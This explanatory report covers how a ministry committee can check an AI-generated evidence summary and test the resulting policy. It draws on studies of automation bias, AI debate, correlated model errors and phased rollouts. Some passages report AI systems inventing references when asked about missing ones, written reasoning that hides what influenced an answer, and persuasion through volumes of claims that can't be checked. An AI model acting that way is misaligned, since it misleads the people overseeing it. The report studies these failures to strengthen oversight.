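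Asking an AI system about missing sources can lead it to invent references. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, ChatGPT reported 13 suitable articles on dental implants but listed only 11. When the researchers asked about the missing two, it invented them. A committee should therefore look for missing sources in the system's saved records instead of accepting an explanation the system writes afterwards.

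A committee can't judge whether an evidence summary is accurate by how well it is written. *Deep Research Agents* describes a test in which non-experts could hardly tell an AI-written medical review from a human one. Members who spend their 10 hours reading the summary from the first page will mostly learn whether it is well written.

### What the guidance asks for

Cochrane and three other organisations that publish research reviews agreed a joint position on AI in November 2025. Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, set out what authors must do. It draws on a set of recommendations called RAISE, short for "Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis". Authors remain responsible for the whole review and must use AI with human oversight. If AI makes or suggests a judgement, they should report:

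- the name and version of the tool and the date they used it
- what they used it for
- why they consider it good enough for this particular review, with evidence
- its limitations, and any financial interest they have in it.

People working alone may not be a safe alternative to AI. In a trial the statement cites, a single person screening abstracts missed 13 percent of the relevant studies. The statement suggests that AI could help as a second reviewer.

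The guidance is for people who write reviews, but an oversight committee can use the same list to decide whether a summary is ready to examine. If the ministry cannot say which version of a model extracted the trial results, or how that version was tested, the committee could send the document back on the first day.

RAISE does not specify how accurate an AI tool has to be. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, offer three possible decisions (proceed, proceed with extra safeguards, or do not proceed) but acknowledge that the field has not agreed on what is good enough. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, surveyed 92 people with an interest in evidence synthesis. They expected AI-assisted work to be roughly 85 to 95 percent accurate on most tasks, and they supported using AI as long as no error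 affected the conclusions. An overall accuracy rate cannot show whether any error does. If a summary makes 6,000 claims and is 95 percent accurate, its 300 false claims might all be harmless, but a summary that is 99.9 percent accurate could still be wrong about transmission.

ARISMA, the guidelines by Moghaddam and Alipour, gives more detailed instructions. The two developed it with comments from 21 researchers and information specialists, and no major review organisation has endorsed it so far. Its requirements address three of the four faults directly:

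- *Omissions.* The team tests its search on a small set of studies that it must find. A search that misses known studies has failed, and the team has to repair it.
- *Misreporting.* A person checks every number that goes into a combined result against its source.
- *Wrong combination.* Experts choose the statistical model and interpret the result. AI may check the arithmetic.

ARISMA also tells teams to log every important AI error and to repeat their tests when the model or its instructions change.

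The committee could not carry out all these checks itself. If 2,000 of the claims in the vaccine summary were numbers that fed into combined results, checking them at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours. The ministry would have to pay people to do this and keep a signed record of each check. These people should not work for the supplier. The committee could then repeat 60 of the checks, chosen at random, in 15 hours. If at least 5 percent of the numbers recorded as correct were wrong, it would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

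### One way to spend 120 hours

If staff have already looked up every source and run the tests for decisive claims, the 12 members could divide their time like this:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read 100 pages each | 40 |
| Have two members separately check each of the 40 decisive claims | 20 |
| Check 120 other claims at random | 30 |
| Repeat 60 of the ministry's checks on numbers | 15 |
| Look for 20 known studies and assess any that are missing | 5 |
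| Redo the main calculations with a statistician | 10 |

If 1 percent of the claims are false, the 120 random checks have about a 70 percent chance of finding an error, compared with 95 percent for 300 checks. The lower chance is reasonable because the hours saved go to the claims most likely to change the recommendation. If the committee distrusts the list of decisive claims, it should cut the 40 hours of reading first and use that time to look for claims missing from the list.

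## How well do human reviewers and other AI systems catch errors?

A plan to check 40 decisive claims depends on members noticing when a claim is false, and even experienced reviewers often don't. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to 607 people who reviewed for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper. Some then received training, but the average for the third paper was only 3.0.

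A recommendation from an AI system exposes reviewers to automation bias, which is too much trust in a machine's output. Psychologists divide it into two forms. A committee member makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as accepting an AI summary's estimate that a vaccine cuts transmission by 60 percent when the cited trial reports 45 percent. A member makes an error of omission by failing to notice a problem that the system did not flag, such as a missing trial.

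### Early evidence on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that tell officials to oversee algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some let an official overrule it, and some demand "meaningful" oversight by a person who understands the system. Green argued that the evidence supported none of these approaches. An agency can get around restrictions on solely automated decisions by having an official sign them. Officials who can overrule an algorithm often do so badly. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same risk score. Explanations meant to help people understand a system can increase their trust in wrong advice.

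Green also objected on political grounds that a rule requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look safe, and that it moves the blame from the agency that chose the system to the person who signed off on its output.

However, public officials do not always defer more to a computer than to a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were about equally likely to follow the prediction in either case. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory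 algorithm in the Dutch tax authority had made them wary.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest early summary, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which would put an average human-AI team at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

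Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. A committee could therefore be good at checking whether rural clinics have working freezers but poor at checking a statistical estimate that none of its members could have produced.

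### What experiments in 2025 and 2026 found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People working with this newer AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but still fell 0.35 short of either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, which supports having the system extract figures while people decide which trials belong together.

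These averages measure overall accuracy, but an oversight committee can reasonably query several sound claims if doing so stops one disastrous error. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how often people notice when a system is wrong. In the study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, about medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of an invented language. They chose between two answers, questioned an AI model for as long as they liked, then chose again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right about exactly three of each person's four questions.

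Participants were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterwards. They would have scored 75 percent by copying its answers. Of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, participants answered 72 correctly, but in 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. They reached the right answer by drawing out contradictions or piecing together information from several questions in only 40 cases, about one in five of the 192. Offering a bonus made no significant difference. The model was an early version of GPT-3.5. A newer one would make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to spot.

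In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants could research the answers online. They became more confident in the system's answers afterwards, even when those answers were wrong. A committee member who researches a false claim online may therefore become more confident in it.

Expertise helps people catch AI errors, at least on familiar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the other nine recruited online workers who had little stake in the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with people at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's advice and could then change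 their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for the West Point group. The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. Many committees make uncorrected mistakes more likely by letting members approve a recommendation with a signature but requiring them to write a report to object.

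Committees also lack the feedback that might teach them when to trust a system. Members who approve a screening programme, for example, may wait ten years to find out whether it worked. In a re-analysis of the 2024 data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found tentative signs that people and AI did better together when participants learned whether they had been right. Explanations were associated with good results when participants got this feedback and with bad results when they didn't.

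### Do committees do better than individuals?

Nearly all of this research concerns one person making one decision. Green limited his critique in the same way, and he proposed an institutional solution. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. A committee has more staff, a wider mix of skills and more time to argue than a lone official. But experiments on groups do not show that these advantages are enough.

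*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong instructions from the automated system and to miss problems it had not flagged. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unflagged problems. This is slightly more encouraging than Green's account, though missed problems are probably the greater risk for a committee reviewing an evidence summary.

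Groups also tend to discuss what everybody already knows. In a *hidden profile* experiment, researchers give each member some shared facts and some facts that nobody else has, and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies and found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

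A committee that divides 1,200 pages among 12 members deliberately creates a hidden profile. One member may know that the main trial excluded people over 75, and another may know that the plan gives most of the doses to people over 75. Each member should write down the important facts from their own pages and circulate them before the discussion starts.

Voting one at a time can hide committee members' doubts. The FDA's advisory committees used to vote this way, but the agency switched to simultaneous votes because it worried that later voters were following earlier ones. If the first three of 12 members praise an AI system's recommendation, the other nine face pressure to agree with both the system and their colleagues.

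I know of no experiment in which a real committee spent weeks reviewing an AI system's policy for a whole population. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful framework, arguing that error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseers are capable of finding them, and whether the available interventions work. A panel of excellent virologists would be unable to detect errors if the supplier showed them only the final ranking, and unable to intervene effectively if the minister could ignore them.

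### Why a persuasive case can be wrong

Good writing is some evidence of good analysis when a person has to do both. Suppose that human analysts produce a clear, well-organised report 90 percent of the time when their analysis is sound and 45 percent of the time when it isn't. If nine in ten analyses are sound, a clear report raises the chance that this one is sound from 90 to about 95 percent. An AI system might write clearly 99 percent of the time whether or not its analysis is sound, in which case a clear report would leave the chance at 90 percent.

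AI systems can also be more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

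The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human speed and keep its messages about as short as the debaters'.

The unrestricted AI's advantage in persuasion seems to have come from the number of claims it could make. It made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation, compared with 12 when it had to write like a human. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, but at 15 minutes per claim, a committee would need more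 than nine hours to check an average one with the unrestricted AI.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about public opinion, but a committee with two weeks to decide would vote long before the effect wore off. However, unlike online volunteers talking to a stranger, committee members have documents, colleagues and a duty to check. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

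A live conversation with an AI system that can defend its own recommendation is a poor way to evaluate the recommendation. The result for the restricted AI suggests that members could take an easy precaution by sending the system written questions through their staff, limiting the length of its answers, and requiring a source for each claim.

### Can the system explain how it reached a result?

An AI system can write a clear explanation of its recommendation, but that explanation is also generated text and may not describe the calculation that produced the recommendation.

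To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and an honest explanation would mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the other cases, the models' written reasoning supported the answer without mentioning the hint. Newer models may do better, but a committee cannot assume so without a similar test.

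People also misreport the reasons for their choices. In an experiment from the 1970s, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the fabric. So an expert's explanation isn't proof of the real reason either. But a ministry with a frozen copy of an AI system can re-run it. If the system's stated reason for rejecting mobile clinics is their cost, staff can halve the cost and run it again. If the ranking doesn't change, cost was not the deciding reason.

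The written reasons are still useful as a list of things to check, because a false statement in them may indicate a false input. But the system may not have relied on a statement even if it is true.

### Four ways to reduce deference

Committee members can record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Each might write down which plan they expect to be best, how far they think the vaccine cuts transmission and what would change their mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. As a group, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, although participants disliked the designs that worked best.

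But people who commit to an opinion first may also resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. For a committee, the main benefit may be having a record of members' initial opinions. If 11 members expected to vaccinate the oldest first and all 11 changed their minds after reading the summary, the committee knows which argument to check.

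A committee can also assign a member to argue against the recommendation. This guarantees that somebody looks for faults, but Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that a person who really disagreed stimulated a group's thinking more than an assigned critic did. The committee should therefore give the task to a member who has doubts, if there is one. It should also give that member staff time, because a critic who has read only the summary will have little to add to it.

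*Planting known errors* measures what share of errors the reviewers catch. A small team outside the committee changes some claims, keeps a sealed list of the changes and reverses them after the review. Suppose the team plants 20 errors and the members find 12 of them, along with nine real ones. Their detection rate is 60 percent, so the document probably had about 15 real errors, of which about six remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could easily be from 36 to 81 percent, which would mean between 11 and 25 real errors.

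Airports use this method by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Adding targets also makes them easier to find, because people miss fewer targets when they are common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching such images missed 7 percent of targets when they appeared in half the images, but 30 percent when they appeared in one in a hundred. Planted errors may therefore keep a committee alert while making it look better at finding rare errors than it normally is. They also give members immediate feedback that would otherwise take years. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, such as a slightly wrong age range, because members will quickly spot obvious ones, such as a negative population.

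Finally, the system could show its second-best option with the strongest argument for it. In the closest test of this, an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when the model was wrong. But they scored 73 percent overall, which was not significantly better than the other group's 69 percent and no better than copying the model. Their confidence also matched their accuracy less well. These results support showing both options when an undetected error would be disastrous, but they don't give reason to expect better decisions on average.

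### Using a second AI model to check sources

A second model can check far more citations than a committee can. The procedure has five steps:

1. Software divides the summary into separate claims.
2. It retrieves the source cited for each one.
3. The second model receives the claim and the source, without the first model's argument.
4. It labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
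5. A person reads every claim that it flagged and a random sample of the others.

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), Wu, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 for this job on answers to medical questions. Its judgements matched a panel of doctors' 88 percent of the time. This is good enough to be useful, but the remaining disagreements can create a lot of work. If the vaccine summary has 60 false claims among 6,000 and the model wrongly flags 5 percent of the true ones, it will produce 297 false alarms, which would take about 74 hours to read at 15 minutes each.

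Comparing a claim with its source is easier than finding a flaw in an analysis. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, gave AI models 83 scientific papers containing 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of the errors, and only 6 percent of the problems it reported matched a known error. AI has improved a great deal since then, so a ministry should test a current model on papers in which it has planted errors, rather than rely on these figures.

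For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for and selected the studies behind the 2026 results above and extracted their data, and a second agent from a different model family audited random samples. Vaccaro and colleagues report high agreement between the agents, but they warn that models from different families may make similar errors. They also checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, though even finding no errors would only have ruled out an error rate above about 10 percent.

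### Two models debating before a human judge

In an AI debate, one model argues that a claim is true and another argues that it is false. Each can challenge the other's evidence, and a human judge decides which side is right. Debate is meant to help the judge recognise flaws, once an opponent points them out, that the judge could not have found alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate between AI models using questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Software marked whether each quotation in the debate came from the text. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time when they saw a debate, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. When a judge heard from only one model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, a stronger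 model made the judge less accurate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on claims about Covid-19, which brings the evidence closer to health policy. Human judges were about 10 percent more accurate after a debate than after advice from one model. The gain was much smaller for people who were initially sceptical of mainstream views.

Debate would suit some of the 40 decisive claims. Two models could argue about whether a trial supports a 60 percent cut in transmission, using quotations that software has checked against the article. Debate would help less if the trial's data were wrong, because both models would quote the same false figure. It also can't establish the correct equity weight, because there is no text to check the answer against, as there is when the question is what a character did in a story. Judges may also favor the more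 skilled debater even when that debater is wrong, as the results on persuasion suggest.

### The re-run of Imperial College's epidemic model

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a report based on CovidSim, a computer model of how an epidemic spreads. The report estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to stop the virus. The UK locked down a week later. Outsiders could not inspect the model's code then.

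The team later published a tidied version of its code. Programmers criticised it, partly because runs that should have been identical sometimes gave different results. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then re-ran the report's simulations under a scheme called CODECHECK, in which an outsider tries to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. His figures were mostly within 5 percent of the published ones.

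Eglen's check refuted the suspicion that the Imperial team could not have obtained its numbers from its model, but it did not establish that the numbers were right. He used the team's own code and inputs, so his results would have repeated any mistaken assumption about the virus. He also used the tidied code, not the original program. His check came about two months after the lockdown began, whereas the vaccine committee has two weeks in total.

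Other researchers learned more by changing the model's inputs. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, started with more than 900 inputs and identified the 19 that mattered most. Three of these, including how well social distancing worked, accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the results. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, used the model to compare policies. They found that adding school closures to some other measures could increase total deaths, which a minister who saw only the headline figure would not have expected. The increase would occur because more people would remain susceptible when the restrictions ended.

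In the most demanding check, an independent team rebuilds the analysis from a written description, using its own code. This can find mistakes that re-running the original code would repeat. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers in economics and political science. It fully reproduced more than 85 percent from the original materials, yet found coding errors in about a quarter.

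If reviewers rebuild an analysis and get a different answer, they still don't know which answer is wrong. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same data to examine whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, mostly because the teams had made different but defensible choices. Such a disagreement is useful to a committee because it means the recommendation depends on a choice somebody made.

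AI could reduce the work of rebuilding analyses, but early results were discouraging. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (2025), Brodeur and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Teams that let AI lead the work had a success rate 57 percentage points below that of teams without AI. Teams that used AI as an assistant reproduced as many results as those without it, but found fewer major errors. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the comparison needs repeating.

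### Why two checkers can miss the same error

Two checks are much better than one only if they miss different false claims. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of false claims. If their misses are independent, together they miss 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. But if the second checker misses 70 percent of the false claims that the first one missed, together they miss 14 percent. With 60 false claims in the vaccine summary, the independent pair would miss about two and the other pair about eight.

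Language models from different companies can make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text.

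*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. When one model was used to grade others, it gave higher marks to models that resembled it. A ministry that hires a second AI company to check the first may therefore get less protection against errors than it expects.

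Staff can plant errors to measure how many false claims two particular checkers would both miss. If they plant 100 errors and the first model misses 20, they can count how many of those 20 the second model also misses. A committee can't work this out from the 60 percent figure, which is about choosing the same wrong answer rather than overlooking the same error.

Staff should choose the second checker by how many planted errors both checkers miss, not by its overall accuracy. If the first checker misses 20 percent of errors, a second that misses 40 percent independently of the first would leave 8 percent undetected. A second that misses only 20 percent of all errors, but 70 percent of those the first missed, would leave 14 percent. The less accurate checker might be a librarian reading the cited trial or a statistician redoing the calculation by hand. People can share blind spots too, particularly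 if they trained in the same field or read the system's explanation first, so staff should test human pairs with the same planted errors.

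## What can be checked only after a policy is in force?

A committee could check every claim in the vaccine plan, find no errors and still approve a policy that fails. The evidence summary describes past trials, but the recommendation depends on how people and clinics will behave under an untried plan. Suppose the summary is right that the vaccine prevents 60 percent of hospital admissions among people who receive it. If 80 percent of people over 70 get a dose, the plan prevents 48 percent of admissions in that age group. If only half do, it prevents 30 percent. The committee can ask whether 80 percent is a reasonable guess, but nobody will know the real figure until the clinics have given the doses.

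To find out whether the policy works, the ministry has to design a test before the policy starts. Once every district has the policy, no districts without it are left for comparison.

### A prediction with a number and a date

The test starts with a written prediction. For example, the ministry could predict that admissions over the next 12 months will be 10 percent lower in the districts that start first than in those that wait, and probably between 5 and 15 percent lower. It should also name the data that will be used to check the prediction, who will do the calculation, and any harm to watch for. An outside body, such as the state auditor, can keep a dated copy.

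Without this record, a ministry can call almost any result a success. If admissions fall by 2 percent, it can take credit, and if they rise by 2 percent, it can argue that they would have risen by more without the policy.

A committee can also use written predictions to judge the system over several policies. If the system gives ranges that should contain the true result 80 percent of the time, about eight results in ten should fall inside them. If the ranges are accurate, four or more results in ten would fall outside them only about 12 percent of the time, so a record that bad would be a reason to distrust the system's next range.

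### Districts that start and districts that wait

A *phased introduction* starts a policy in some areas before others. Mexico used one for Progresa, which paid poor families whose children attended school and health check-ups. In the evaluation, 320 randomly chosen communities started in 1998, and another 186 waited more than a year.

The districts that wait show what would have happened without the policy. Suppose admissions fall by 17 percent in the districts that start first and by 8 percent in those that wait, perhaps because the winter was mild. The policy then probably reduced admissions by about 10 percent from what they would otherwise have been. A ministry that looked only at the first group would have credited the policy with the full 17 percent.

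The groups also have to be large enough to distinguish the policy's effect from luck. Suppose each contains 500,000 people and normally has 200 admissions per 100,000 a year, or 1,000 in total. If the policy works as predicted, one group will have about 900 admissions and the other 1,000. The *standard error* measures the size of gap that luck alone typically produces. For independent counts like these, it is roughly the square root of their sum, or about 44, so the expected gap of 100 is about 2.3 standard errors. Statisticians usually start to take a gap seriously at about 2 standard errors, because luck alone produces a larger one only about 5 percent of the time.

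| True fall in admissions | Expected gap | Gap in standard errors | Chance of a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 4.7 | Over 99% |
| 10% | 100 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 5% | 50 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 3% | 30 | 0.7 | 10% |

Even if the prediction is right, this test has more than a one-in-three chance of being inconclusive. It would usually fail to distinguish a 3 percent fall from chance variation. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall that small, the ministry would need about 17,000 admissions in each group, which means following 8.6 million people per group for a year. The country has only 10 million people, so the ministry would have to withhold the policy from half of them for nearly 21 months.

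These figures hold only if chance alone separates the groups. Real districts also differ in age, income and how readily their doctors admit patients. If each group consists of ten districts of 50,000 people, and underlying admission rates vary between districts with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the expected gap is only about 1.6 standard errors. With two districts of 250,000 in each group, it falls to about 1, because one unusual district can have a large effect on its group's rate. The ministry therefore learns more from many small districts than from a few large ones with the same total population.

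Drawing lots for the order in which districts start a policy stops officials from beginning with the districts most likely to do well. Analysts can also compare each district with its own earlier years, which removes lasting differences between districts but adds chance variation from those years. Neither method corrects for effects that cross district borders. A vaccine that slows an epidemic in one district may also protect the district next door, which would make the vaccine look less effective than it is.

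### When to stop

The ministry should agree on thresholds for stopping before anyone has seen a result. Suppose the first districts normally have two cases of a serious allergic reaction a month, and the ministry agrees to pause vaccination if there are seven or more in any month. Luck alone would trigger a pause in about 5 percent of years. If the vaccine tripled the rate to six a month, the rule would lead to a pause within three months about 78 percent of the time.

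Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If analysts check the admissions once, luck will produce a gap of at least two standard errors about 5 percent of the time. If they check ten times as the data build up, and stop at the first such gap, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19 percent. Researchers running medical trials deal with this by requiring a larger gap at early checks.

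A threshold can also let the remaining districts get a policy sooner if it is clearly working. In either case, the rule should name the person who acts on it, who may not be the person who can suspend the system.

### How Greece tested travellers in 2020

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 but could test only a fraction of them for Covid-19, so its government used a system called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. Before they arrived, travellers filled in a form with their country, region, age and sex. Eva sorted them into types, used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each type, and distributed the next day's tests among the country's entry points.

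Eva reserved some tests for types of traveller on which it had little data. If it had tested only the types with the highest known infection rates, it would have found many cases at first but might have missed that another type had become dangerous. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recent travellers of one type tested positive, but none of 10 from another. The infection rate in the second type could still easily be 5 percent or more, so testing a few more of them would be worthwhile.

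Bastani and colleagues estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on each country's published figures, such as cases per person. Every border used Eva, so there was no comparison group. The researchers could still estimate how many cases a different rule would have caught because Eva had tested many types of traveller.

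The comparison is therefore modelled, and the people who made it had helped to design or run Eva. It also measures infected travellers found at the border, not illness prevented in Greece, which would matter more to a minister.

Eva automatically chose which travellers to test, but people kept control of broader border policy. The government, advised by a scientific committee, used Eva's estimates when deciding which countries' travellers needed a negative test before departure, and could reject them. Eva's mistakes were easy to correct because results came back within days and the next day's tests could be reassigned.

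### What the evaluations of QCovid measured

QCovid, the risk model England used to extend its shielding list in February 2021, did well in tests of its predictions. Nafilyan, Humberstone and colleagues applied it to the records of almost 35 million adults in England (*An external validation of the QCovid risk prediction algorithm*, 2021). In the first wave, the 5 percent of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for about 66 percent of Covid deaths among men and 72 percent among women.

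This is good evidence that QCovid identified people in danger, but not that telling them to stay at home helped. England added everyone above the threshold at the same time, so no group waited and could serve as a comparison. Many of those people also moved up the queue for a vaccine, and the winter wave was already receding. A later fall in their deaths could have come from the advice, the vaccine or the receding wave. Researchers could compare people just above the threshold with people just below it, who were at almost the same risk, but they would still have trouble separating the effect of the advice from that of the vaccine.

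The original shielding policy began in 2020 without QCovid. In a Welsh study of it, *Did the UK's public health shielding policy protect the clinically extremely vulnerable*, Snooks, Watkins and colleagues (2023) found that 5.9 percent of shielded people had a confirmed infection, compared with 5.7 percent of everyone else. Shielded people were already sicker and probably had more tests, so the policy may have worked better than these figures suggest. Nobody can say how much better, because in Wales, too, there were no similar people who had not received the advice.

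### The dispute over the NHS platform's benefits

England's NHS Federated Data Platform reached hospitals in stages from April 2024, which could have allowed a comparison like the one between districts. NHS England had written in *Measuring the impact* that before deploying anything widely, it would be "confident about the value it will deliver". It measured that value mainly by comparing hospital trusts with their own past.

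NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) reports that trusts using the tool for scheduling operations had treated 111,589 additional patients by the end of March 2026. It also reports that at trusts using OPTICA, a tool for planning discharges, delay days fell by 13.58 percent among patients who stayed more than a week. A delay day is one that a patient spends in hospital after being declared fit to leave.

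NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* explains how additional operations are counted. Analysts multiply a trust's weekly average before it adopted the tool by the number of weeks since, and count any operations above that number as additional. Suppose a hospital did 200 operations a week, then hired two surgeons and did 206. After 100 weeks, analysts using this method would credit the tool with 600 additional patients, and the total would grow by six every week.

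The discharge figure compares a year before adoption with a year after. If delays were already falling by 1.2 percent a month and kept falling at that rate, the figure would show a fall of about 13.5 percent even if OPTICA had no effect. The calculation also appears to use each trust's latest 12 months, so for an early adopter the two periods could be years apart.

The Health Foundation (2026), a health charity, compared trusts that used OPTICA with trusts that did not. It found no meaningful difference in discharge delays or in their trend. Performance at the trusts using OPTICA had been improving gradually before they adopted it, and continued to do so at about the same rate. According to a case study on NHS England's website, one trust, South Tyneside and Sunderland, had cut delay days by 37 percent among patients who stayed more than three weeks, but the Health Foundation found a marked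 deterioration there. It added that OPTICA might still be useful to staff in other ways.

According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking*, the charity included all patients, whereas NHS England counted only those who stayed more than seven days, the group it intended the tool for. A benefit limited to long stays would look smaller across all patients. But if long-stay patients accounted for 70 percent of delay days, a 13.58 percent fall among them would still cut the total by 9.5 percent. The difference in patients therefore probably explains only part of the disagreement between the two analyses.

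Campaigners found another weakness by asking for results from individual trusts. Computer Weekly's *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove* reports that 13 of the 41 trusts using the scheduling tool did fewer operations after adopting it, with a combined fall of 9,073. Results varied widely between trusts, which the national total didn't show. The falls don't prove that the tool did harm, because this is also a before-and-after comparison, and a hospital might, for example, have closed a theatre for repairs.

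### What the statistics regulator found

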